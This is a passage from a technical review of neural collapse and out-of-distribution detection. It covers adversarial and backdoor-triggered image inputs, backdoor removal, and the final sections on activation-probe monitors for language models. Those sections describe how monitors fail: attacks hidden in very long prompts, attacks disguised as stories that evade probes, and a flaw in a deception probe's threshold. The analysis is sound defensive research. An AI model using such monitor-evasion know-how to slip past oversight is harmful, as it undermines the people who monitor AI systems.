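Harun and colleagues trained five networks this way on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on eight other datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft, pets and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Detection error in the table is the FPR95 of the energy score. New-class error is the error of a probe trained to recognize the other dataset's classes. Each cell gives the encoder's value, then the projector's.

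| Network | NC1 | Detection error | New-class error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 / 0.39 | 87.6% / 65.1% | 41.9% / 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | 1.76 / 0.34 | 86.2% / 69.7% | 47.7% / 63.1% |
| ResNet34 | 0.74 / 0.25 | 85.1% / 70.5% | 50.7% / 61.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 / 2.75 | 90.9% / 83.2% | 52.6% / 63.5% |
| ViT-Small | 1.61 / 0.82 | 91.4% / 82.1% | 51.1% / 62.6% |

In all five networks, the projector was more collapsed, detected unfamiliar images better and was worse for learning new classes. The same pattern appeared across the layers of VGG17 on four of the datasets. A layer's degree of collapse correlated at 0.77 with its detection performance and at −0.60 with its performance on new classes.

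Both comparisons confound collapse with depth. Later layers are more collapsed, but they also come after more processing aimed at the class labels, and either difference could explain the better detection. To separate the two, we need to compare networks that differ in collapse at the same layer.

### Same layer, different collapse

Harun and colleagues report such networks in their ablations, where they changed one part of the VGG17 design at a time. All values below come from the projector.

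| Version of VGG17 | NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Head also fixed as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No entropy penalty | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Batch normalization in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.5% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Entropy penalty doubled | 0.428 | 65.9% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.8% |
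| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The correlation between NC1 and detection error is only 0.07, or 0.19 without the one-layer projector. If stronger collapse caused better detection, error should rise more clearly down the table. The full method has the lowest error even though five other versions are more collapsed. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

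The one-layer projector deviates too far from the pattern for that explanation to hold. Its NC1 is slightly lower than the full method's, but its detection error is 22 points higher. It is also more than four times as collapsed as the encoder that feeds it (NC1 of 1.67), yet its detection error is no lower than the encoder's 86.6%.

The comparison with unmodified networks also counts against the claim that stronger collapse makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. An ordinary VGG17 has an NC1 of 0.77 and a detection error of 94.9%. The encoder in the modified VGG17 is much less collapsed, with an NC1 of 2.18, but has a lower error of 87.6%. In ViT-Tiny, the full method reduced detection error from 90.2% to 83.2% while NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75.

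Averages also hide opposite effects on different datasets. Fixing the head as a simplex produced by far the strongest collapse. It cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 48.2% to 26.5%, but raised it on flowers from 42.4% to 73.0% and on pets from 76.3% to 96.1%.

Even the best version accepts about two-thirds of unfamiliar images. On aircraft, its error is 99%, worse than the 95% of an uninformative score, so most aircraft are scored as more normal than many ordinary test images, possibly because ImageNet-100 has a "wing" class that shows aircraft wings. It also contains about 20 dog breeds, which makes the pet photographs a hard and perhaps unfair test.

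The study shows that a frozen two-layer projector improves the energy score, but not that collapse is the reason. The energy score was also the only detector it tested. Scores based on distance to the class means depend more directly on tight clusters, so the projector might have improved them more.

### An older worry: feature collapse

Before neural collapse was named, researchers estimating how uncertain a network should be were concerned about a related problem called feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a normal one. Neural collapse concerns training examples of the same class, so either can occur without the other. In the table of spreads and shifts, neural collapse makes σ small and feature collapse makes δ small.

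*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ, which compares an input's features with a stored centre for each class. Distance from the centres can't identify unfamiliar inputs if the network maps them onto those centres. DUQ therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input.

Two later methods, SNGP and DDU, instead limit how strongly each layer can stretch distances. In a residual block x + g(x), suppose that g never changes the distance between two inputs by a factor of more than c, where c is below 1. The block then preserves at least 1 − c of any distance, because

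‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖.

A chain of such blocks can't merge two different inputs, which also rules out perfect NC1. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth (0.5¹⁰) of the original distance, so an unfamiliar input could still end up very close to a normal one.

The guarantee also can't cover a whole network that reduces the number of dimensions. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a ResNet-18 usually has 512 features. No continuous function can map every possible image to a different point in that smaller space, so some inputs must merge. A good classifier should ignore some differences anyway, such as a little noise in a photograph. The merging is a problem for detection if it removes differences that the detector needs.

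### Training on one kind of image

Networks may be especially likely to lose such differences when all their training images come from one source. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study networks trained on a single domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. A classifier of tissue types doesn't need to represent that its inputs are microscope slides, because all of them are, but that information would make it easy to reject a photograph of a street.

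Their theorem splits an input x into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other. It assumes that training finds a representation z that keeps all the information about the label y and minimizes the information-bottleneck loss

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much the label matters. The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning that z reveals nothing about the domain features.

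The reasoning is short. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(x; z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z | x_y),

and because x_d and x_y are independent, the last term is at least I(x_d; z). Any information about the domain therefore raises the first part of the loss. It can't improve the second part, since only the class features predict the label during training. The best representation drops it.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption of full compression. Standard training minimizes cross-entropy, usually with weight decay, and this objective doesn't directly penalize I(x; z). Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and they extend the argument to partial compression using Fano's inequality, which relates mutual information to the lowest possible error rate.

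A second gap is that mutual information over the training data can't describe how a network responds to values that never occur in that data. For example, a network trained on grey X-rays could contain a unit that responds only to colour. The unit would be inactive on every training image, so it would carry no information about them, and removing it would leave the information-bottleneck loss unchanged. But it would still respond strongly to a colour photograph.

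Weight decay is a better reason to expect this loss of sensitivity. In a linear classifier with an L2 penalty, weights that never help predict the label shrink to zero, so the classifier stops responding to the corresponding input directions. A deep network does not necessarily lose this much, because the filters it uses to find edges in tissue also respond to edges in other images.

### How much of the domain remains?

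Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets, including butterflies, playing cards, food and satellite images. For each, they held out about a third of the classes as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. They also used inputs from other domains, including handwritten digits, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

FPR95 in this study follows the reversed convention, so it is the false-alarm rate on normal images when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The table averages results over ten of the datasets and excludes a dataset of rocks, which the researchers treat as an outlier. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a large and varied set of images.

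| Network and detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet50, softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet50, energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet50, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |

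The last two rows, which use the same architecture and the same kind of detector, give the best evidence that training on labels removes useful information. Fine-tuning on labels made inputs from other domains much harder to detect, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 25.4%. But it made new classes in the same domain easier to detect, lowering the rate from 79.7% to 61.9%.

Energy and Mahalanobis distance use the same ResNet50 features, but Mahalanobis distance had well under half the false alarms on other domains. For kidney tissue, the false alarm rate was 79.2% with energy and 3.8% with Mahalanobis distance. The features must therefore still differ between domains, mostly in directions that the classifier head ignores.

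Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d; z). Good detection proves that the features contain information about the domain, but poor detection may only mean that the score does not use it. Their abstract also overstates the false-alarm rate for handwritten digits with a network trained on colon tissue. It gives 53%, which is the average over eight datasets. The rate for digits alone is 38.2%.

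Their remedy combines the two kinds of features. A filter first measures the distance between an image and its nearest training images in frozen DINOv2 features, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images fall within. A detector on the fine-tuned network then checks the rest. When the second detector also used nearest neighbours, false alarms on other domains fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, and the rate for new classes stayed at about 64%.

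The filter works less well when the training images are varied. On the rock dataset, the combined detector still had a false-alarm rate of 52.5%, because outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop raised the threshold. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training images instead of 99% reduced the rate to 27.9%.

### Restoring what the labels discard

Running a second network for every input is costly. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, try to build the missing information into the classifier during training. Their method, teacher-guided training, has four steps:

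1. Compute the features u of each training image with a frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher.
2. Subtract their overall average and remove the part that lies along the differences between class means. What remains reflects variation that the labels do not explain.
3. Add a small extra head to the classifier and train it to predict the direction of this remainder, alongside the usual cross-entropy loss.
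4. Discard the teacher and the extra head after training.

Teacher-guided training does not increase the compute needed to run the finished classifier. Across eight single-domain datasets, it lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's false-alarm rate on other domains from 35.0% to 22.7% in a ResNet-50. For new classes in the same domain, the rate fell only from 70.3% to 68.4%. The energy detector also improved on average, but its false-alarm rate on clothing images rose from 15.8% to 53.7%.

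The study's results for individual datasets allow a more direct test of whether collapse causes the failures. The second column below gives the share of variance within classes, so a low value means strong collapse. The last two columns give the false-alarm rate of Mahalanobis distance on other domains.

| Training images | Variance within classes | Test accuracy | Ordinary training | With teacher |
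|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.9% | 99.7% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Food | 2.0% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Clothing | 2.8% | 98.4% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Satellite | 6.5% | 99.3% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Kidney tissue | 7.2% | 78.9% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Yoga poses | 65.1% | 84.8% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Waste | 77.2% | 90.0% | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 89.5% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 33.9% |

After ordinary training, the strongly collapsed networks were no worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The five most collapsed networks had an average false-alarm rate of about 18%, compared with about 30% for the other three. The two networks with the lowest accuracy had the highest false-alarm rates, which suggests that a network that has learned its task poorly may also detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

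The teacher's benefit fits the collapse account better. It reduced false alarms for all five strongly collapsed networks, but for only one of the other three. In this table, the average false alarm rate falls from 22.5% to 15.6%. The paper's summary reports a larger drop, from 25.6% to 13.9%, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results.

Yang and colleagues also prove that distance scores lose sensitivity to a change of domain if normal and unfamiliar inputs look alike within the main class directions and both vary little outside them. Their measurements suggest that most of their networks had not reached this failure, because unfamiliar inputs often did not meet the second condition. In 38 of 40 training runs, unfamiliar inputs varied more outside the main directions than normal inputs did.

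### L2 normalization, cited for both sides

Papers on both sides of this debate cite *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023). They trained ResNets that divide each feature vector by its length before passing it to the head. These networks collapsed earlier in training and detected unfamiliar inputs better on the benchmark used for DDU. The paper links the two results but does not claim that collapse is the only cause.

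Harun and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as evidence that collapse helps detection, which matches what the paper reports. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it for the opposite claim, that collapse harms detection and that normalization partly offsets this harm.

*Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), a second paper by the same team, suggests how the confusion could arise. Haas, Yolland and Rabus argue that normalization frees the length of the features from the constraints of collapse, which preserves more information. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have lengths 5 and 0.5, but both become (0.6, 0.8) after normalization. The loss is therefore the same for both, and training puts no direct pressure on their lengths to match.

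Normalization can therefore strengthen collapse in the normalized vectors while relaxing it in the vectors before normalization. After normalization, the vectors can contract onto the class means. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) supports this, finding faster training and stronger collapse with normalized features. Before normalization, the vectors' lengths can still differ between normal and unfamiliar inputs, and a detector can use that difference. A paper that reports NC1 for such a network should specify whether it was measured before or after normalization.

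In VGG17, Harun and colleagues found that normalization lowered NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and detection error from 68.9% to 65.1%. Here too, the stronger collapse may not explain the better detection, because normalization also keeps unusually long feature vectors from distorting the energy score.

### Does the difference reach the last layer?

The two sides agree more than they seem to, because the answer depends on whether the features preserve the property that distinguishes an unfamiliar input. Tighter classes can make that property easier to detect if it is preserved, but if it is lost, no score computed from those features can recover it, however tight the classes are.

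Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that we shouldn't expect a classifier's features to retain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns what separates its own classes, and an unfamiliar input may differ from them in some other way. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, which is different from testing whether the input comes from the same source.

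Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the unfamiliar inputs. The training task doesn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and their features overlap heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

To find out how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues used an oracle, their term for a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both normal and unfamiliar images. They applied it to two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

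If a linear oracle fails, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is hard to read, but it may still be there. Suppose three classes lie at the corners of a triangle and all the unfamiliar inputs lie at its centre. No straight line can separate the centre from all three corners, but the distance to the nearest corner easily does.

Their other experiment examined information that is present in the features but hard to use. They ran principal component analysis on normal and unfamiliar features together and kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. The features already contained most of the readable difference between normal and unfamiliar inputs, but irrelevant directions obscured it.

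A real detector can't use directions chosen this way, because choosing them requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs. The choice also doesn't carry over from one kind of unfamiliar input to another. In one vision transformer, the best 32 directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misguided and that combined scores, ensembles and larger models don't fix it. They are right that good classification doesn't guarantee good detection. But a detector that measures something slightly different from unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two usually coincide. In the kidney-tissue network, Mahalanobis distance caught 95% of images from other domains with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, although the network had not been trained to recognize them.

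Anyone with examples of the unfamiliar inputs they expect can also use the oracle to diagnose why a detector fails. If an oracle on the last layer succeeds where the detector fails, a different score may be enough. If the oracle succeeds only on an earlier layer, the detector should use that layer, just as a probe may have to because of the tunnel effect. If it fails at every layer, the designer probably needs another network, such as a frozen pretrained one. These tests cover only the kinds of input included in the examples.

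## Can an abnormal input still land on a class mean?

An abnormal input can land very close to a class mean. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them, move close to the mean of a wrong class. So do inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network has learned to associate with one class. Some differences from normal inputs remain in the last layer, but earlier layers can preserve clearer ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

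### Typical is not the same as correct

Suppose a collapsed network has its class means at (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs. Normal features vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions. Now take two photographs of dogs:

| Photograph | Features | Prediction | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Normal inputs farther from their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered by an attacker | (0.95, 0.05) | cat | 0.5 | 78% |
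| Badly lit | (−0.6, 0.1) | dog | 17 | 0.02% |

A detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs has a threshold of about 6. It accepts the first photograph, which the network gets wrong, and rejects the second, which the network gets right.

Under NC4, the nearest class mean is the predicted class's mean, so the distance to it doesn't depend on the true class. A real photograph of a cat could have the same features as the altered image of a dog, and then no score computed from those features could tell the two apart.

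### Adversarial inputs jump between corners

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested how stable the simplex is. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 until the training features collapsed, then changed each pixel of the training images by at most 8/255 of the brightness range to increase the loss as much as possible. Accuracy on the altered images fell to zero, and their features, grouped by true class, formed neither tight clusters nor a simplex. Random noise of similar size barely affected the collapse metrics, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

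The simplex disappears partly because the images are grouped by their original class. If altered cat images end up at the dog, truck and ship corners, their average lies between those corners. When Su and colleagues grouped the images by predicted class instead, each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as the original mean of that class, though the lengths of the means varied.

They then pushed every image towards one chosen wrong class and succeeded every time. The means of the altered images again had nearly the angles of a simplex, but their lengths were uneven and the images were more spread out around them.

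An attack only has to move an image away from its true class, so it isn't obvious why the image should arrive at another corner. The gradient suggests a reason. If y is the true class, the loss rises fastest in the feature direction

Σ_c P_c w_c − w_y,

where P_c is the predicted probability of class c. Once a wrong class c′ has nearly all the probability, this direction is close to w_c′ − w_y. Under NC3, it runs parallel to the line from m_y to m_c′, so features that start at the true corner and follow it pass through the wrong one.

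Attacks can also overshoot the target class mean m_c′. With ten classes, moving from m_c towards m_c′ by 1.5 times the distance between them gives a vector 1.6 times as long as m_c′ and 18° away from it. Overshooting could explain the uneven lengths, although a real attack changes pixels and can't move the features freely.

### Networks trained on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training replaces the training images with altered versions that keep their correct labels. Su and colleagues found that the features of the original and altered training images then formed the same simplex, though those of the altered images were more spread out. The trained networks were much less robust to altered test images, with accuracy below 40% and features that formed no simplex.

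Another method, TRADES, trains on the original images and penalizes any difference between predictions for the original and altered versions. It also produces robust networks, but their collapse metrics were about ten times higher than after adversarial training, and no simplex formed. A network can therefore be robust without collapsing. Imposing the geometry might still help, and *3D-ANC* (2025) tries this by spacing class centres evenly in classifiers of 3D point clouds.

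### Why robustness can grow while attacks still succeed

The founding study seems to suggest otherwise, because its networks became harder to fool as they collapsed. For each of the 21 networks, Papyan and colleagues used an algorithm called DeepFool to search for the smallest change to each of 100 test images that altered the prediction, then divided the length of the change by the length of the image. They averaged this ratio over the images. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the median increase across networks was 0.025 and the mean increase was 0.245.

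The mean is so much higher than the median because some networks improved far more than others. Eleven of the 21 gained no more than the median, so the other ten must have gained at least 0.49 on average. The median is a better guide to what a typical network gained.

A gain of 0.025 is small compared with the attack that Su and colleagues used. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the brightness range, so shifting every pixel by 8/255, as they did, changes a standardized image by about 0.13 of its length. If the smallest successful change rose from 0.02 to 0.045, the network would be more than twice as robust by the founding study's measure, but an attack of 0.13 could still succeed. The founding study measured how far an image must move to cross a boundary, while Su and colleagues measured where it lands after a stronger attack.

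Papyan and colleagues expected the simplex to resist noise because its nonzero singular values are equal, so the head doesn't amplify noise more in some directions than in others. Their argument fits the result for random noise, but it covers only the last layer. Collapse determines how the class means are arranged, but it doesn't limit how much the earlier layers can stretch a small change in the image. Suppose two class means are a distance D apart, so the boundary is D/2 from each. If the earlier layers can stretch a small change by a factor of K, a change of about D/(2K) in the image may be enough to cross the boundary.

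### Triggered inputs look typical

A backdoor enters during training, when an attacker adds a trigger to some images and labels them all as one target class. The network then assigns new images containing the trigger to that class. (Researchers also plant backdoors in language models to test anomaly detectors.)

Because the altered training images have the target label, NC1 pulls them towards the target mean, as it does mislabelled images. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measured this in a deep ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The means of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target mean. Adding the trigger to images from those classes reduced the distances to 1.1 to 1.8 units and clustered the images more tightly than clean images of the same classes.

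Genuine images of the target class typically lay about 2.2 units from their own mean. Together, the distances and spreads show that, for most of the nine classes, triggered images were typically closer to the target mean than genuine images were. A detector based on distance would therefore accept most of the triggered images. A large batch of them might still be detectable as a tight cluster slightly away from the target mean.

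### A backdoor can distort the whole geometry

A backdoored network may look abnormal even if each triggered image looks normal. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) compared clean and backdoored ResNets. The table shows the most heavily poisoned network for CIFAR-100 and for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs.

| Metric | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, backdoored | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, backdoored |
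|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 5.06 |
| Uneven lengths of class means | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.178 |
| Uneven lengths of weight vectors | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.280 |
| NC3 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.238 |
| NC4 disagreement | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 16.8% |

The effect was large on GTSRB, but on CIFAR-100 it appeared mainly in the head, and NC1 was slightly lower in the backdoored network. That lower NC1 contradicts the paper's statement that clean networks were at least as collapsed on every metric. On CIFAR-10, NC1 and NC4 did not differ significantly between the clean and backdoored networks, which fits Granziol's finding that triggered images collapse onto the target mean.

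Class size may explain part of the distortion. Moving 5% of the images from every other CIFAR-100 class into the target class makes the target about six times as large as any other class. Unequal class sizes distort the simplex even without a trigger, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the trigger's.

### Removing a backdoor with a new simplex

Gu and colleagues used the same idea to remove backdoors:

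1. Replace the head's weights with a randomly oriented simplex.
2. Freeze the new head.
3. Fine-tune the other layers on a small set of clean images.

The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target class. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that the network still assigned to the target class after the method was applied with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. A "tailored" trigger is one the attacker designed for that particular network.

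| Network and trigger | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a new simplex head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, simple | 95.1% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18, tailored | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| Vision transformer, simple | 87.1% | 20.5% | 1.2% |
| Vision transformer, tailored | 100% | 100% | 10.8% |

The method slightly improved the ResNets' accuracy on clean images. In the vision transformer with the simple trigger, it lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.0%, and to 87.6% when only 1% of the training data was available. The transformer results come from single runs, while the ResNet results are averages of ten runs.

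The method was less reliable against a trigger that changed the look of the whole image. The attack's average success rate fell from 100% to 14.9% but varied widely between runs, and accuracy on clean images dropped from 93.7% to 85.4%.

It is less clear whether the symmetry itself removes the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 whose head was fixed as a simplex throughout training. The backdoor still worked on 90.7% of triggered images, so a symmetric head doesn't show that a network is clean. When they then replaced the simplex with a different random one and fine-tuned the network, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.6%.

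The original head in that experiment was already symmetric, so the improvement can't have come from restoring symmetry. More likely, the new head breaks the link between the trigger's features and the target class, and fine-tuning on clean images does not rebuild it. Repeating the experiment with a random head that isn't a simplex would test this.

### Traces in earlier layers

As an adversarial image passes through the network, its representation has to move from its true class to the wrong one, so earlier layers may still reflect the true class. Su and colleagues applied the nearest-class-mean rule to early layers of ordinary networks and classified about 40% of adversarial images correctly, although the full network got all of them wrong.

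Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, turned this into a detector. They recorded each class's average activations at every residual block as a path through the network. They then compared a new image's path with each class's path, using the average cosine across layers, and flagged the image if even its best match was poor.

Suppose an adversarial image has cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with its true class at three successive layers, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 with the wrong class. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, both below the study's threshold of about 0.69, so the detector flags the image, although at the third layer alone it would match the wrong class well.

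Sun and colleagues left out the most collapsed layers, where the similarities were too high to be useful. The detector caught 80% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-20, and its accuracy was 83% in a ResNet-18. But Sun and colleagues chose the threshold using both clean and adversarial images, and the attack was designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who also tried to fool the detector might succeed more often.

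### Ranking test inputs by instability

Comparing saved versions of a network from different stages of training can also reveal likely errors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, used this to decide which unlabelled test inputs people should check first. Their score has two parts:

- instability, the average difference between the final network's predicted probabilities and those of 30 saved versions
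- closeness to a decision boundary, measured by how small the gap is between the final network's two highest probabilities

For example, if a saved version of the network gives two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the final network gives them 20% and 80%, the difference is 0.5. The method standardizes both parts and adds them.

Liu and colleagues used neural collapse only to choose saved versions of the model. They measured how much the cosines between the head's weight vectors varied in each version, then selected versions that covered a wide range of values. The score therefore doesn't measure an input's distance from a class mean or from the simplex.

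The paper tests the method on 14 pairings of datasets and networks, including four that classify text. Ranking quality measures how quickly errors appear relative to a perfect ordering, which scores 1. The paper reports that the method improved on others by 1.5% to 16.6% for the full ranking and by 4.9% to 20.6% for the first 500 inputs. The method averaged 0.909 for the full ranking, compared with 0.885 for the best competitor.

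Instability alone also scored 0.885. Adding the collapse-based selection raised this to 0.903, but just over half of the gain came from one transformer text classifier trained on film reviews. The selection made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

On adversarial images, the method ranked second over the full list, scoring 0.937 against 0.946 for a method that learns from labelled errors. The paper also claims second place for the first 500 inputs, but five methods have higher averages in its results.

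### Which abnormalities leave a trace?

Abnormal inputs are easiest to detect when their features fall between the class means or away from the directions those means span. Many ambiguous images and some ordinary out-of-distribution inputs have such features. However, *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes the failure to detect structurally simple inputs to the compression that collapse causes.

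Adversarial and triggered inputs usually leave weaker traces, such as an unusual feature length or a slight offset from the class mean. An attacker who knows about the detector may be able to reduce these too. An ordinary image that the model confidently misclassifies may leave no trace if its features match those of the wrong class. Catching the error then requires information from outside the last layer.

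## What do probe-based monitors on language models actually read?

Probe-based monitors on language models pick up both the property they are meant to detect and whatever correlated with it in the probe's training data, such as alarming words, obedience to instructions or the model's confidence. They can work well on familiar inputs, but their accuracy often falls when those correlations change. Neural collapse explains little of this, because a language model is trained to predict the next token, which is usually not the property being monitored.

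### From training data to an alarm

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, describe a typical monitor. It looks for conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They built it for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta:

1. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 requests with high or low stakes. The researchers removed those that a simple word-counting classifier found too easy.
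2. They ran the requests through Llama and recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80, which they had chosen by cross-validation.
3. They trained a probe to turn the activations at all token positions into one score.
4. They tested the probe on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes, mental health discussions and attempts to provoke harmful answers in several languages.

The probe has to combine many tokens into one score, and the method matters. Using only the last token worked poorly. The best method on the development data was an attention probe, which computes

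score = Σ_j a_j ⟨v, h_j⟩, with a_j proportional to exp⟨q, h_j⟩,

where h_j is the activation vector at token j. The vector v rates each token, and q determines how much that rating counts. In one request, v gave the word "jammer" a high rating, but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classed the request as low-stakes.

The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on the new datasets, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors, and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes requests, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

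Such a threshold produces mostly false alarms if the property is rare. If one request in 1,000 were high-stakes, then among a million requests the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

A probe that takes little compute can therefore be more useful as a filter. McKenzie and colleagues sent a language model the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. For all but the strongest language model, the combination did better than either monitor alone.

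Adding training examples from the setting where the monitor will run also helps. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 32 such examples raised the average AUROC to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. This suggests that the activations already contained most of the necessary information, but the probe had learned from the synthetic training data to use the wrong parts of it. The remaining mistakes support this reading. For example, the probe flagged a harmless question about using an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

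### Long prompts and a production monitor

Kramár and colleagues faced a different kind of shift when building monitors to detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, but users can hide an attack inside a very long one.

Averaging over tokens then fails because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few in the attack. Suppose each of an attack's 20 tokens scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The attack alone averages 4, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages about −0.9999. Taking the highest token score instead would catch the attack, but a single stray high score among the harmless tokens would also set off an alarm. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

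The table shows the share of harmless long prompts each monitor flagged and the share of attacks it missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the disguised attacks by rewriting harmful requests as parts of a story.

| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
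| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. None of the monitors handled disguised attacks well.

A monitor's threshold reflects its purpose. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question counted less than a missed attack, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable. The probe they selected had a weighted test error of 2.64% but missed many disguised attacks.

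They also use two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model, which is more expensive to run. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

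### Lies, compliance and alarming words

Deception probes are harder to build because it is difficult to collect examples of a model lying on its own initiative. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one of their probes on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

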